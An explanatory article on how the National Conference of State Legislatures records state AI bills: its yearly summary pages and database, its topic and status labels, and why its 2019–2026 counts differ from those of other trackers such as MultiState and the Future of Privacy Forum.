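# The National Conference of State Legislatures' record of state AI legislation: its database and annual summaries

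## What is NCSL, and what does it publish on state AI legislation?

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) is a bipartisan organization that serves the lawmakers and legislative staff of the 50 US states, the District of Columbia and the US territories. It was founded in 1975, according to Ballotpedia's *National Conference of State Legislatures*, and has offices in Denver and Washington. It tracks state bills on many subjects, including artificial intelligence. Its record of AI bills begins in 2019 and now consists of several web pages and a searchable database.

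Much American lawmaking on AI happens in the states, and it is hard to follow because each legislature has its own calendar, bill numbering system and website. NCSL's record collects the bills in one place, where a reporter can find out how many states have passed AI laws and a legislator can see how other states have worded theirs.

### What NCSL does and who pays for it

NCSL does research for legislatures, and it also lobbies for them. Its research work includes writing policy briefs, running training and holding meetings where lawmakers compare notes. NCSL calls itself an "effective and respected advocate for the interests of the states" in a note printed with its report *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Hooshidary, Canada and Clark, 2024).

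NCSL lobbies the federal government. Its members vote on policy directives and resolutions, which express what state legislatures want from federal policy. These are not meant as bills for lawmakers to introduce at home, according to *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* by MultiState, a government relations firm that runs its own list of AI bills. So NCSL does not use its directives to recommend one state AI bill over another. But in May 2025 it opposed a proposal for Congress to ban states from regulating AI for ten years (NCSL, 2025).

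Legislators and legislative staff govern NCSL together. Its bylaws provide for a 63-member Executive Committee made up of 41 legislators, 21 staff members and one nonvoting legislator who represents the international affiliates. The officers come from both parties. Its 2025 annual report listed Marcus Evans, a Democrat and assistant majority leader in Illinois, as president and Barry Usher, a Republican and majority whip of the Montana Senate, as president-elect.

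About a third of NCSL's money comes from the legislatures themselves. Its *FY 2025 Proposed Budget* (2024) put total spending at $39.0 million and projected 35% of revenue from state appropriations (in effect, membership dues), 51% from grants and contracts, and 11% from meetings. Dues ranged from about $25,000 for the Northern Mariana Islands to $650,000 each for California and Texas. NCSL's *General Fund FY 2026 Budget Request* had a similar total of $39.4 million, with $13.0 million in appropriations and a reduced $17.4 million for work under grants and contracts.

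State legislatures can decline to pay NCSL's dues, but most pay. Wyoming's leaders considered leaving over dues of roughly $293,500 for two years but stayed after NCSL made its case to them in person, WyoFile reported. The dues rise gradually. Colorado's went from $187,400 in fiscal 2015 to $250,800 in fiscal 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *History of Appropriations for Joint Governmental Agency Dues*.

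NCSL also recorded $4.1 million in private contributions in fiscal 2023, compared with $11.7 million in appropriations. A related charity, the NCSL Foundation for State Legislatures, appears to have lobbyists on its board. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles nonprofits, names board members from three organizations, none of them an AI company: America's Credit Unions, the Service Employees International Union and the American Hotel and Lodging Association.

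A small team maintains NCSL's record of AI legislation. The 2025 budget listed about 191 full-time posts across NCSL, but only three in the team's program, which covers financial services, technology and communications. Grants or contracts were to cover most of the cost of those three posts, two of which were vacant in May 2024. The program also handles privacy, cybersecurity, broadband and alcohol sales. The Washington office, which coordinates the lobbying, had 14 posts.

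### Some terms of state lawmaking

A few features of state legislatures affect how to read any list of their bills.

Most states have two-year sessions that start in an odd-numbered year, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. New Jersey and Virginia start theirs in even-numbered years. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold a regular session only every other year, and had none in 2024. A drop in bills from one of those four in an even-numbered year is therefore not evidence that the state has lost interest in AI.

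In many states, a bill that has not passed by the end of the first year of a two-year session carries over to the second. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites an estimate of at least 240 new AI bills by February 1, 2026, in addition to many carried over from 2025. Anyone who keeps a list of bills has to decide whether to count a carried-over bill under 2025, 2026 or both.

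Two-year sessions also make it ambiguous which year a bill belongs to. NCSL's *AI Legislation Trends Across the States* (2025), a slide presentation to state arts agencies, labels Hawaii's SB 2284 as 2023, although the linked text is dated July 5, 2024, and labels California's A 1836 as 2024. The codes in both links use 2023, the first year of the session. It is therefore safer to match NCSL's bills against another list by session and bill number than by year alone.

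A bill is "enacted", or becomes law, when the legislature passes it and the governor signs it or lets it take effect, or when the legislature overrides a veto. In their November 2024 report, Hooshidary and colleagues described a New York bill on government use of automated decisions that had passed that year but had not yet been enacted because it was still waiting for the governor's signature.

By contrast, the legislature "adopts" a resolution, usually to express a view, set up a study or urge someone else to act, and most resolutions are not binding. The 2025 slides include a resolution from Pennsylvania, HR 81, on AI and copyright.

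NCSL's maps of the 2024 and 2025 sessions obscure this distinction by grouping laws and resolutions in a single category, "Enacted or Adopted Legislation". A state in that category may have passed a detailed law on AI or only adopted a resolution, and a reader has to check the list of bills to find out which.

Under **preemption**, federal law can override state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. The ten-year moratorium that NCSL opposed in 2025 would have barred states from regulating AI, but Congress dropped it. Narrower proposals have followed. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed a similar bill, some laws in NCSL's record could become unenforceable without being repealed.

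### The AI pages

NCSL's AI legislation is spread over six places:

| Page | Bills it covers | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legislation Related to Artificial Intelligence | 2019 to 2022 | Online by May 2024 |
| Artificial Intelligence 2023 Legislation | 2023 | Online by May 2024 |
| Artificial Intelligence 2024 Legislation | 2024 | Online by May 2024 |
| Deceptive Audio or Visual Media ("Deepfakes") 2024 Legislation | 2024, deepfakes only | Online by May 2024 |
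| Artificial Intelligence 2025 Legislation | 2025 | Online by March 2025, updated July 10, 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Legislation Database | 2025 onward | Monthly updates |

The May 2024 dates come from a list of web resources that NCSL gave out that month, so some of the pages may be much older. The deepfakes page covers faked audio and video of people, and a full picture of 2024 requires both that page and the main summary for the year. NCSL's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2024) gathers the legislative tracking, primers, issue briefs and podcasts under headings such as education, elections and the workforce, but has no list of its own.

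NCSL's record of state AI legislation goes back to 2019, but its database starts with 2025. People often confuse the two dates and describe the database as covering AI bills since 2019. A search in it for Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems, for example, will not find the original bill. For anything before 2025, readers have to open the summary page for the right year.

NCSL's own wording probably contributed to the confusion. In an October 2024 article, NCSL (2024) referred readers to an "Artificial Intelligence Legislation Database" for details of bills from 2023 and 2024. The current database starts with 2025, so the name most likely referred to the older summary pages. The resource list in the September 2025 slides included the four summary pages and the deepfakes page but no database. This suggests that the database launched after September 2025, though the list may have left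 it out.

The 2025 summary, which is typical of the yearly pages, starts with a general introduction. beSpacific's *Artificial Intelligence 2025 Legislation* (2025) reproduced this introduction from the version of March 22. It defines AI as "the use of computer systems to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence" and mentions ways that state governments might use it, such as inspecting health care facilities and making roads safer. An overview of the session follows, with examples of measures that passed. The rest of the page, by far the largest part, lists bills by state. Each entry gives the bill's number and title, its status (pending, failed, enacted and so on), a short summary and one or more topic labels.

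NCSL's summaries describe each year's legislation, and readers can use the database to find, for example, every enacted bill on a single topic. Both cover 2025, but only the database covers 2026.

### How NCSL gathers the bills

NCSL describes its method only briefly. Its staff identify the bills, and they include every AI bill that legislators introduce, whether or not it advances. They update the database monthly, and each bill number links to the full text. News From The States names Heather Morton, who directs the technology program, as the analyst who tracks state legislation.

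The record includes every introduced bill, and most bills in any legislature fail, so most entries describe proposals rather than laws. Because updates are monthly, the record can fall behind, mainly in spring, when many legislatures are busiest and a bill can go through several stages between updates.

The text of the bills comes from State Net, LexisNexis's commercial service for tracking legislation. Nearly all the bill links in the September 2025 slides and in the report by Hooshidary and colleagues lead to State Net or LexisNexis pages, not to the legislatures' websites. Several of the links have "ncsl" or Morton's name in their codes, which suggests NCSL has an account with the service.

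NCSL does not name a source for the status entries, but State Net could supply them. State Net follows AI bills closely enough that LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026) could report more than 150 of them, in 19 states, by mid-January. A program with three posts would also probably struggle to check the progress of every AI bill in the country by hand. Most likely, State Net supplies the text and the status, and NCSL's staff decide which bills count as AI bills and which topics to assign them. This is an inference from the links and the size of the team.

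If it is right, an error in a bill's status could come from either organization. Readers who rely on the status should confirm it on the legislature's own site.

NCSL's record for a given year also keeps changing after the main legislative sessions end. In the slides of September 9, 2025, NCSL counted 475 bills from that year under its label for private-sector use of AI. By early 2026, IAPP was citing an NCSL count of 589. Some of the difference must be bills from legislatures that were still meeting in the fall, and some may be older bills that staff found or relabeled later. NCSL has not broken down the difference. Any count cited for 2025 therefore needs a retrieval date.

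## How does NCSL sort AI bills?

NCSL sorts AI bills by topic and by how far they have progressed. In March 2026, its database had 25 topics and eight statuses, and users could also filter by state, year, author, keyword and bill number. A bill can have several topics but only one status at a time.

### The topics

Most of the topics fall into five rough groups:

| Group | Topics |
| --- | --- |
| Who uses AI | Government Use, Private Sector Use, Health Use, Education Use, Judicial Use |
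| Harms and misuse | Deepfake, Child Pornography, Criminal Use, Elections |
| Duties | Notification, Impact Assessment, Provenance, Audit, Responsible Use |
| Institutions and money | Studies, Oversight/Governance, Appropriations, Taxes |
| Wider effects | Effect on Labor/Employment, Education/Training, Housing, Energy |

"Provenance" covers records of where content came from, including whether AI made it. "Notification" mostly means telling people that AI is in use. Some other category names are easier to misread.

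The "Studies" topic covers more than studies. It includes bills "creating a task force, advisory body, commission" or other regulatory or oversight body, according to *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's analysis of NCSL's summaries for 2019 to 2024. It therefore overlaps with "Oversight/Governance". In 2024 Utah's S 149 created a state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and NCSL filed the bill under "Oversight/Governance" but not "Studies", although it seems to fit both. A search for new AI agencies needs to cover both topics.

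NCSL defines "Responsible Use" more narrowly than the name implies. The label is for bills against AI tools that contribute to "algorithmic discrimination, unjustified differential treatment", or effects that disadvantage people because of their characteristics. Illinois's H 3773, which bars employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for race when they screen applicants with predictive software, fits this definition well. But NCSL also gave the label to New Jersey's AR 141, a resolution urging AI and content-sharing platforms to make voluntary commitments against harmful content. That resolution has little to do with discrimination, so NCSL's staff seem to apply the label more loosely than they define it.

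The two education topics are also easy to confuse. "Education Use" covers AI use by schools and other educational institutions, while "Education/Training" seems to cover teaching people AI skills. Tennessee's S 1711, which requires schools to adopt policies on AI use by students and teachers, is labeled "Education Use." New Jersey's 2024 budget, which funds technical education in AI, is labeled "Education/Training." South Carolina's budget, which pays for a high school AI curriculum, has both labels.

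NCSL sometimes labels similar bills differently. It filed Maryland's 2024 budget bill, S 360, under "Appropriations" and "Education Use", but filed California's, A 107, only under "Government Use". Someone searching for AI bills under "Appropriations" would therefore miss California's budget.

### Why the topics do not add up

Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn found that about half of the bills from 2019 to 2024 had a single topic and a third had two. A few had many more. Maryland's S 818, on state agencies' use of AI, had six, Florida's S 1680 had seven and Washington's S 5838 had eight. The Washington law set up a task force to study AI's effects on workers, minorities and the public, so most of its topics are subjects for the task force to study rather than things the law regulates.

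In September 2025 NCSL charted that year's bills by topic:

| Topic | Bills | Topic | Bills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private Sector Use | 475 | Responsible Use | 100 |
| Government | 251 | Appropriations | 100 |
| Criminal Use | 195 | Housing | 69 |
| Education Use | 165 | Elections | 56 |
| Health | 152 | Child Pornography | 45 |
| Studies | 142 | Energy | 35 |
| Notification | 128 | Provenance | 33 |
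| Education/Training | 127 | Judicial Use | 31 |
| Effect on Labor/Employment | 119 | | |

The 17 numbers sum to 2,223, about twice the number of bills. A month later, *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy policy nonprofit, put NCSL's total for the year at 1,033. So the average bill had a little over two topics, and adding the topic numbers together counts many bills more than once.

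The overlap also makes percentages hard to compare. NCSL's 475 private-sector bills would be about 46% of the 1,033, but in a pie chart of the NCSL bills by category, Gluck and colleagues gave private-sector use only 10.5%. Their slices sum to roughly 100%, so they probably put each bill in one category. A bill on health insurers' use of AI, for example, might have gone under health alone. Both figures can be right if nearly half of the bills involved private companies' use of AI but another category described the main subject of most of those bills better.

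### The statuses

The statuses include pending, to governor, enacted, adopted, vetoed, failed and "failed - adjourned". "Adopted" is for resolutions. "Failed - adjourned" means the session ended before the bill passed, and plain "failed" appears to cover bills that died in other ways.

A bill listed as "Pending" may be stuck in its first committee or may already have passed one chamber, so the label is a poor guide to its chances. Even so, the *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, from the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data, uses NCSL's status field to follow bills' progress. The center calls the field the "best available proxy" because its main data source, Plural Policy, has no standard set of stages that works across states.

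Other organizations may use the same words differently. Gluck and colleagues, for example, counted bills as "enacted" once they had passed both chambers, even if they still needed a governor's signature. Nine of the 20 bills in their list of enacted laws were at that stage. NCSL gives such bills a separate status, "to governor".

Old statuses can also stay on NCSL's pages for a long time. *Deceptive Audio or Visual Media (“Deepfakes”) 2024 Legislation* (2025) is a copy of an NCSL page that circulates under the name of the news site Common Dreams. The copy dates from June 2025 but still lists two California bills on AI-generated child sexual abuse images, A 1831 and S 1381, as "to governor". The governor's deadline for acting on that session's bills was in September 2024. A reader who counted only the enacted bills on the page would have left both out, even if the governor had signed them.

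### A worked search: the deepfake laws of 2025

A legislator looking for every deepfake law that states passed in 2025 could search NCSL's database with the year set to 2025, the status to "enacted" and the topic to "Deepfake", leaving the state blank. This search excludes resolutions, as the legislator wants, but it could also miss some laws.

One reason a search for the "Deepfake" topic may miss some laws is that the topic may be newer than many of the bills. NCSL's September 2025 chart had bars for criminal use, elections and child pornography, but none for deepfakes. If NCSL added the topic later and did not go back over every bill, some deepfake laws from early 2025 will have only the older labels. Repeating the search with each of those three topics and removing the duplicates could find them.

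Keyword searches help, but "deepfake" alone will miss some relevant laws. The law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* lists Colorado's SB 288, enacted in June 2025, under the title "Intimate Digital Depictions Criminal & Civil Actions". NCSL's summary of Alabama's H 161, a 2024 law listed on its deepfakes page, describes a crime of creating, recording or altering a private image without consent, and mentions neither deepfakes nor AI. Other useful search terms are "synthetic media", "digital replica", "likeness", "digital impersonation" and "intimate image". For images of children, searches work best with both "child pornography" and "child sexual abuse material", because states use both terms.

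The legislator should then repeat the search with the status "to governor" and check any results on the state legislature's website, in case NCSL has not yet recorded a signature.

Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) gives a rough check on the result. It counted 64 deepfake laws by July 10 of that year, including 42 about sexually explicit deepfakes and eight about political communications. Ballotpedia and NCSL may define deepfake laws differently, so their totals need not match. But if a search for the whole year returned only 30 laws, it would almost certainly have missed some.

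The last step is to read the bills, partly because some results will barely concern deepfakes. Connecticut's H 5262, also on the 2024 deepfakes page, is mainly about a school survey on sexual abuse. The page includes it because it also changed the wording of criminal statutes to cover digitally created images of children.

Laws with the same label can also work very differently. Three laws on NCSL's 2024 deepfakes page deal with deceptive media about candidates or elections:

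- Alabama's H 172 makes it a crime to distribute materially deceptive media to influence an upcoming election.
- Arizona's S 1359 allows deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election if they carry a clear disclosure that they include AI-generated content.
- Arizona's H 2394 lets a candidate or any other citizen of the state sue over a digital impersonation, but in most cases the plaintiff can get only a court declaration, not damages.

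A legislator who wants to copy one of these needs to know who can enforce it, what the penalty is and what exceptions there are. NCSL's short summaries give some of this, but only the full text has all of it.

### What the topics leave out

Each topic label shows that a bill touches a subject, but not how strict the bill is or how much of it is about AI. "Responsible Use" covers both New Jersey's request for voluntary commitments and Colorado's S 205, which requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. NCSL filed a South Carolina law on real estate brokers, H 4754, under "Private Sector Use" because one provision makes brokers responsible for work they produce with AI. The rest of the law covers matters such as licensing and continuing education.

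Gluck and colleagues tested this on a larger scale by sorting NCSL's 2025 bills according to whether they set obligations for industry. They found that 295 (30%) did and 685 (70%) did not. These counts total 980, so the researchers seem to have left 53 of the 1,033 bills unsorted. NCSL had given 475 bills the private-sector label. Even if all 295 bills with obligations and all 53 unsorted bills had that label, more than 100 private-sector bills would set no obligations for industry. It would therefore be a mistake to cite 475 as the number of bills that regulate business.

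The private-sector label also misses some bills that regulate business. NCSL filed Colorado's S 205, one of the best-known state laws on private companies' use of AI, under "Impact Assessment", "Notification" and "Responsible Use", but not "Private Sector Use".

NCSL has no separate topic for chatbots or for the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, though state lawmakers took up both subjects in 2025. Gluck and colleagues have categories for both in their list of 210 bills. They put California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, under frontier models and liability. NCSL has to use broader labels for it, most likely "Private Sector Use", which it would share with hundreds of other bills. The quickest way to find SB 53 in the database is by state, year and number. NCSL usually shortens bill numbers, so the entry is probably under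 "S 53".

Chatbot laws are harder to find because there are more of them and not all of them use the word "chatbot". A search for that word should find Maine's LD 1727 and Utah's HB 452, which Gluck and colleagues list as chatbot laws. It could miss another law on their list, New York's S 3008-C, because that bill regulates "AI companions", and few people would think to look for chatbot rules there because it is a budget bill.

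### Changes between the older pages and the database

NCSL's older summaries also left out bills that were only about facial recognition or self-driving cars, which, like deepfakes, had separate pages. The split for deepfakes goes back at least to the bills of 2023, since NCSL's *State Legislation Update* (2024) lists the 2023 AI summary and the 2023 deepfake legislation as separate items.

NCSL's list of AI measures that passed in 2024 overlapped with its deepfakes page, so adding the two together counts some laws twice. Alabama's H 172 and Colorado's H 1147, which cover deepfakes in elections, were in both. Alabama's H 161 and the two Arizona laws were only on the deepfakes page.

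The 2024 and 2025 totals are hard to compare because NCSL kept a separate list of deepfake bills in 2024 but includes them in the main database for 2025. Ballotpedia counted 52 deepfake laws by July 10, 2024, enough to affect a national total significantly. To compare the years fairly, a researcher would need to merge the two 2024 lists and remove the duplicates. It is less clear where NCSL puts bills on facial recognition and self-driving cars. Its September 2025 chart had no bar for either, so anyone studying them should check for separate NCSL pages before relying on the database.

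The topics have also changed. A chart of 2024 bills in NCSL's *Federal Legislative Update* (2025) had 23 categories, the September 2025 chart had 17, and the database had 25 topics by March 2026. Some of these differences may only be in presentation. Gluck and colleagues' breakdown of the 2025 bills has a small slice for "Oversight/Governance", which NCSL's 17-bar chart lacks, so NCSL may have left out minor topics to save space, and a topic missing from the chart could still have had bills.

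Even topics that kept their names may not be comparable from year to year. From 2019 to 2024, Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn counted more bills on government use (296) than on private-sector use (264). In 2025, private-sector bills outnumbered government-use bills 475 to 251. Legislators probably did focus more on business, but part of the change could come from labeling. If NCSL left the private-sector label off a law as prominent as Colorado's S 205 in 2024, it may have left it off other bills that year and used it more freely in 2025. Checking this would require relabeling a sample of bills from 2024 and 2025 by the same rules.

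Researchers who want the whole period have to combine the pages themselves. The Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data combined five NCSL sources to get about 2,600 bills from 2019 onward. It matches these to its own data by state and bill number, which can pair the wrong bills when a state reuses a number in a later session. Connecticut, for example, used Senate Bill 2 for a broad AI bill in 2024 and for another in 2025.

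## What do the yearly counts show, and why do other trackers differ?

According to NCSL's lists, state legislatures considered fewer than 100 AI bills a year from 2019 to 2022 and more than 1,200 in 2025. Most of that growth is real, but some probably comes from changes in what NCSL counts. Other trackers use different counting rules, and their totals for 2025 range from 56 to 1,208 bills.

### The yearly totals

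Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn counted 888 bills from 2019 to 2024 in NCSL's summaries for the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 470 were from 2024, 132 were from 2023, and the other 286 were from 2019 to 2022. Legislatures approved 142 (16%), enacting 127 bills and adopting 15 resolutions.

The two researchers also gave each year's split by party control, in percentages precise enough to recover the underlying numbers. The bill counts for 2019 to 2022 in this table, and all the approvals up to 2024, were calculated from those percentages.

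| Year | Bills | Enacted or adopted | Date of count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 75 | 21 (2019 and 2020 together) | End of sessions |
| 2020 | 61 | See 2019 | End of sessions |
| 2021 | 84 | 17 | End of sessions |
| 2022 | 66 | 10 | End of sessions |
| 2023 | 132 | 26 | End of sessions |
| 2024 | 470 | 68 | End of sessions |
| 2025 | 1,033 | About 100 | October 2025 |
| 2025 | Over 1,200 | Measures in roughly 45 states | March 2026 |
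| 2026 | Over 800 | 14 | March 20, 2026 |
| 2026 | 1,100 | No figure | April 14, 2026 |

The number of bills did not rise steadily before 2023. It doubled that year, in the first sessions after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and more than tripled in 2024. The share that passed stayed between 14% and 20% throughout, so states passed more AI laws because legislators proposed more bills.

The increase from 2024 to 2025 is harder to interpret because NCSL's 2024 total leaves out bills that were listed only on its deepfakes page. MultiState's count, which covers deepfakes in both years, is a useful check. It slightly less than doubled, from 635 bills to 1,208, while NCSL's grew by a factor of more than two and a half. The number of laws on MultiState's list grew by about half, from 99 to 145.

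NCSL's private-sector counts look less reliable than its totals. IAPP cites an NCSL estimate of 86 private-sector bills in 2023, which would be about 65% of that year's bills. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn found 264 private-sector bills across all six years, so the share in 2024 was at most 38%. In 2025 it rose back to nearly half. Legislators' interests probably don't change that much from year to year, so these shifts again suggest uneven labeling.

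### How 38 states became 45

NCSL counted more than 300 bills in the first half of 2024, and its total for the year eventually reached 470. The 2025 figures also grew, and people still quote the early ones.

The most quoted count dates from July 2025. Built In's *State AI Regulations* reports it as 38 states enacting more than 100 AI laws in the first half of the year. "Laws" is probably too narrow a term, since NCSL's figure most likely includes resolutions. That fall, Chelsea Canada, a program principal at NCSL, told a conference of state chief information officers that legislators had introduced roughly 1,000 bills and enacted about 100, PYMNTS (2025) reported. In December, LexisNexis' *Top Issues for State Lawmakers in 2026* (2025) cited an NCSL analysis that put the number of states at 40.

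In March 2026 an NCSL policy associate told a committee of the Arizona House that the figures were now over 1,200 bills and roughly 45 states, according to Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the meeting.

Timing explains part of this. Some governors were still signing bills in July, and a few legislatures, including California's, were still passing them. MultiState's totals also rose late in the year, from 1,136 bills and 136 laws on November 21 to a final 1,208 and 145.

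Timing can't easily explain the rise from 40 states in December to 45 in March, because few legislatures pass anything in the last weeks of the year. A few states may have approved only resolutions, since LexisNexis wrote that 40 states had "enacted" measures, while the Arizona figure also covered adopted measures.

NCSL may also have added deepfake laws late. Ballotpedia's mid-year count of 64 deepfake laws would have been most of the roughly 100 AI measures that NCSL then listed as approved. Adding those laws later would have raised both the number of bills and the number of states. Or the figure of 45 may be imprecise, since it is a rounded number from a talk that reached the public through an AI summary.

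The rise in bills, at least, fits NCSL's other numbers. Its private-sector count grew by 24% between September 2025 and early 2026, so growth of about 16% in the total is not surprising.

### The count for 2026

On March 20, 2026, the database had over 800 bills for the year, from 44 states and the District of Columbia, according to *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), a post by the Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank. The post listed 726 bills as pending or awaiting a governor's signature, and 14 measures in 13 states as enacted or adopted.

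Citizen Portal (2026) reported that an NCSL speaker told an Alaska House committee the count had reached 1,100 by April 14. That is up to 300 more bills in under four weeks, when many sessions were winding down. NCSL's monthly updates could explain some of the jump, because bills filed in February might not have been in the database by March 20.

The 2026 total also seems to include bills from 2025. The Free State Foundation gives four examples of measures that passed in the 2026 sessions, and three have 2025 in their codes. The code for New York's S 8831 may only reflect the start of a two-year session, but a senator probably introduced Vermont's S 23, on AI videos of political candidates, early in 2025 because its number is so low. According to MultiState, 23 states let bills carry over from 2025 to 2026. Adding NCSL's totals for the two years would therefore count some bills twice.

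Later figures for 2026 do not appear to come from NCSL. Engine, a group that represents startups, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states by about the middle of the year in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026), a report from NCSL's own summit in July, also gives a figure of more than 1,500.

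States have introduced more AI bills but have not so far passed more AI laws. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, slightly fewer than by the same date in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The center separately counted 28 laws on data centers.

### Which bills pass

Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's figures for 2019 to 2024 show large differences between topics:

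| Topic | Proposed | Approved | Share approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studies | 169 | 36 | 21% |
| Government use | 296 | 52 | 18% |
| Responsible use | 138 | 16 | 12% |
| Private-sector use | 264 | 23 | 9% |
| All bills | 888 | 142 | 16% |

Bills that set up a study or task force were more than twice as likely to pass as bills on companies' use of AI. This is unsurprising, since a task force costs little and a rule for business gives someone a reason to oppose it. The passage rate for private-sector bills may be slightly too low, because laws like Colorado's S 205 lack the private-sector label.

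These rates also understate how often an idea becomes law, because legislators often file several bills on one problem and pass only one. In New York and several other states, a single law often requires two companion bills, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025).

The states that introduce the most AI bills don't necessarily approve the most. New York had by far the most bills from 2019 to 2024, with 128, but approved only three (2%), while Utah approved eight of nine (89%). Companion bills lower New York's rate, but even if every bill had a companion and each pair were counted once, the rate would still be under 5%. Fifteen states approved more AI measures than New York did, led by Maryland with 14.

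The pattern by party is similar. Republicans controlled between 55% and 59% of legislatures over the period. Those legislatures produced 26.5% of the bills but 40.9% of the approvals, while Democratic ones produced 69.0% of the bills and 57.0% of the approvals. The rest came from divided legislatures and from Nebraska, which has only one chamber. The approval rate was about 25% under Republican control and 13% under Democratic control. New York accounts for some of the gap, but without it the Democratic rate would still be only about 16%.

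Gluck and colleagues found almost the same split in 2025, though they classified bills by the main sponsor's party and used a much narrower set of bills. Republicans sponsored 25% of the bills introduced and 40% of those that passed.

Democratic and Republican legislatures also passed different kinds of bills. All the impact assessment bills that Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn found to have passed were in Democratic legislatures, and all the bills on criminal or judicial use were in Republican ones. They also found that bills from Republican-controlled legislatures focused more on government use of AI. Republican legislatures' higher rate therefore doesn't show that they are more eager to regulate AI companies.

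### Why the totals for 2025 differ

Several other organizations counted the 2025 bills:

- MultiState includes almost anything related to AI.
- Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab also has a large total, and the most laws of any tracker here.
- The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, found nearly 600 bills in 45 states.
- Gluck and colleagues, at the Future of Privacy Forum, looked for bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI.
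- IAPP leaves out deepfake bills and those aimed at one sector, which it treats separately in IAPP's *US State AI Legislation*.

| Tracker | Scope | Bills | Laws | Date of count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCSL | Any AI bill or resolution | 1,033, later over 1,200 | About 100 | October 2025 and March 2026 |
| MultiState | Very broad, with self-driving cars and facial recognition | 1,208 | 145 | Full year |
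| Vanderbilt AI Law Lab | Apparently broad | 1,065 | 219 | 2025 |
| Transparency Coalition | AI-related bills | Nearly 600 | 73 | Late October 2025 |
| Gluck and colleagues | Bills that affect private companies | 210 | 20, including 9 unsigned | October 2025 |
| IAPP | Broad private-sector rules only | 56 | 6 | July 2025 |

**Definitions** explain most of the spread. MultiState's breakdown of the 136 laws it had found by November 21 shows how much depends on them:

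| What the law does | Laws |
| --- | --- |
| Addresses deepfakes | 65 |
| Sets rules only for government use of AI | 19 |
| Sets no requirements, such as a law creating a task force | 26 |
| Sets requirements for private developers or deployers | 26 |

A tracker that leaves out deepfakes omits almost half of these laws. One that covers only duties on private companies counts 26, most of them narrow. Fifteen of them apply to deployers in a single field or a specific use, such as Nevada's AB 325, which bars utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency. MultiState classed only four, including California's SB 53, as broad requirements for developers.

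Definitions can also differ between trackers with similar totals. MultiState's list of 26 bills and Gluck and colleagues' list of 20 appear to cover the same subject, but they share only 12. Gluck and colleagues' list omits three laws on health insurers' use of AI to review treatment, from Maryland, Nebraska and Texas, that MultiState includes. It also has Connecticut's SB 1295, which changed a data privacy law to cover automated decisions and is missing from MultiState's list.

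Gluck and colleagues' tracker is narrow even by their own test. They judged that 295 of NCSL's bills put obligations on industry, but their own tracker has only about 160 such bills, out of 210 in total. None of its 18 categories is for deepfakes or elections, which probably explains some of the difference.

**Cut-off dates** matter most for California, where the governor decides on many bills in the fall. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counted 22 measures passed out of 260 as of June 27. That count and IAPP's July count were both too early to include SB 53.

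Counting too early can also include bills that never become law. Eight of the nine unsigned bills that Gluck and colleagues counted were from California. Three of these, SB 7, SB 11 and AB 1064, are missing from MultiState's November list, although SB 7 would have put clear duties on employers, which suggests the governor did not sign them. The ninth, New York's RAISE Act on frontier models, was still pending. So 16 of the 20 bills were probably law by late November.

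**Resolutions** have a smaller effect. From 2019 to 2024, 15 of the 142 passed measures on NCSL's lists were resolutions, or about 11%. If the proportion was similar in 2025, leaving them out would lower NCSL's total of about 100 by only about ten.

This makes Vanderbilt's 219 laws hard to explain. They are 21% of the bills it counted, compared with 12% for MultiState, and resolutions alone would not explain the difference. The lab may have included laws that mention AI only briefly, such as state budgets, or counted companion bills separately. A Stanford University report cited by Delaware Public Media gives a total of 150 laws for 2025, close to MultiState's 145, so Vanderbilt's figure looks like the outlier.

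**Counting rules** can vary within one tracker. MultiState merges New York's companion bills when it counts laws but not when it counts bills introduced, which slightly lowers the share that pass. Its list of 2025 laws includes two from Virginia that the governor signed in 2024, because they belong to the session that ended in 2025.

### Trackers built on NCSL's lists

Two university trackers started from NCSL's pages, and both ended up with something different.

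American University's *2019-2022 State-Level Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*, by Caroline Thompson, combined NCSL's lists with LegiScan, a legislative database. Thompson found 152 bills, while Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn counted 286 for the same years. Of Thompson's 152 bills, 27 became law, in 14 states, and 16 of those laws set up a task force or defined its work.

The gap is mostly in the early years. Thompson had 36 bills for 2019 and 58 for 2022, while the party percentages in the later tally imply 75 and 66. The number of bills therefore rose by about 60% on one count and fell by about 12% on the other. NCSL may have added older bills to its pages after Thompson used them, or Thompson may have dropped bills that had little to do with AI. Bills carried over from one year to the next could also appear twice in NCSL's yearly lists. With the counts this far apart, it's risky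 to claim a trend for the years before 2023.

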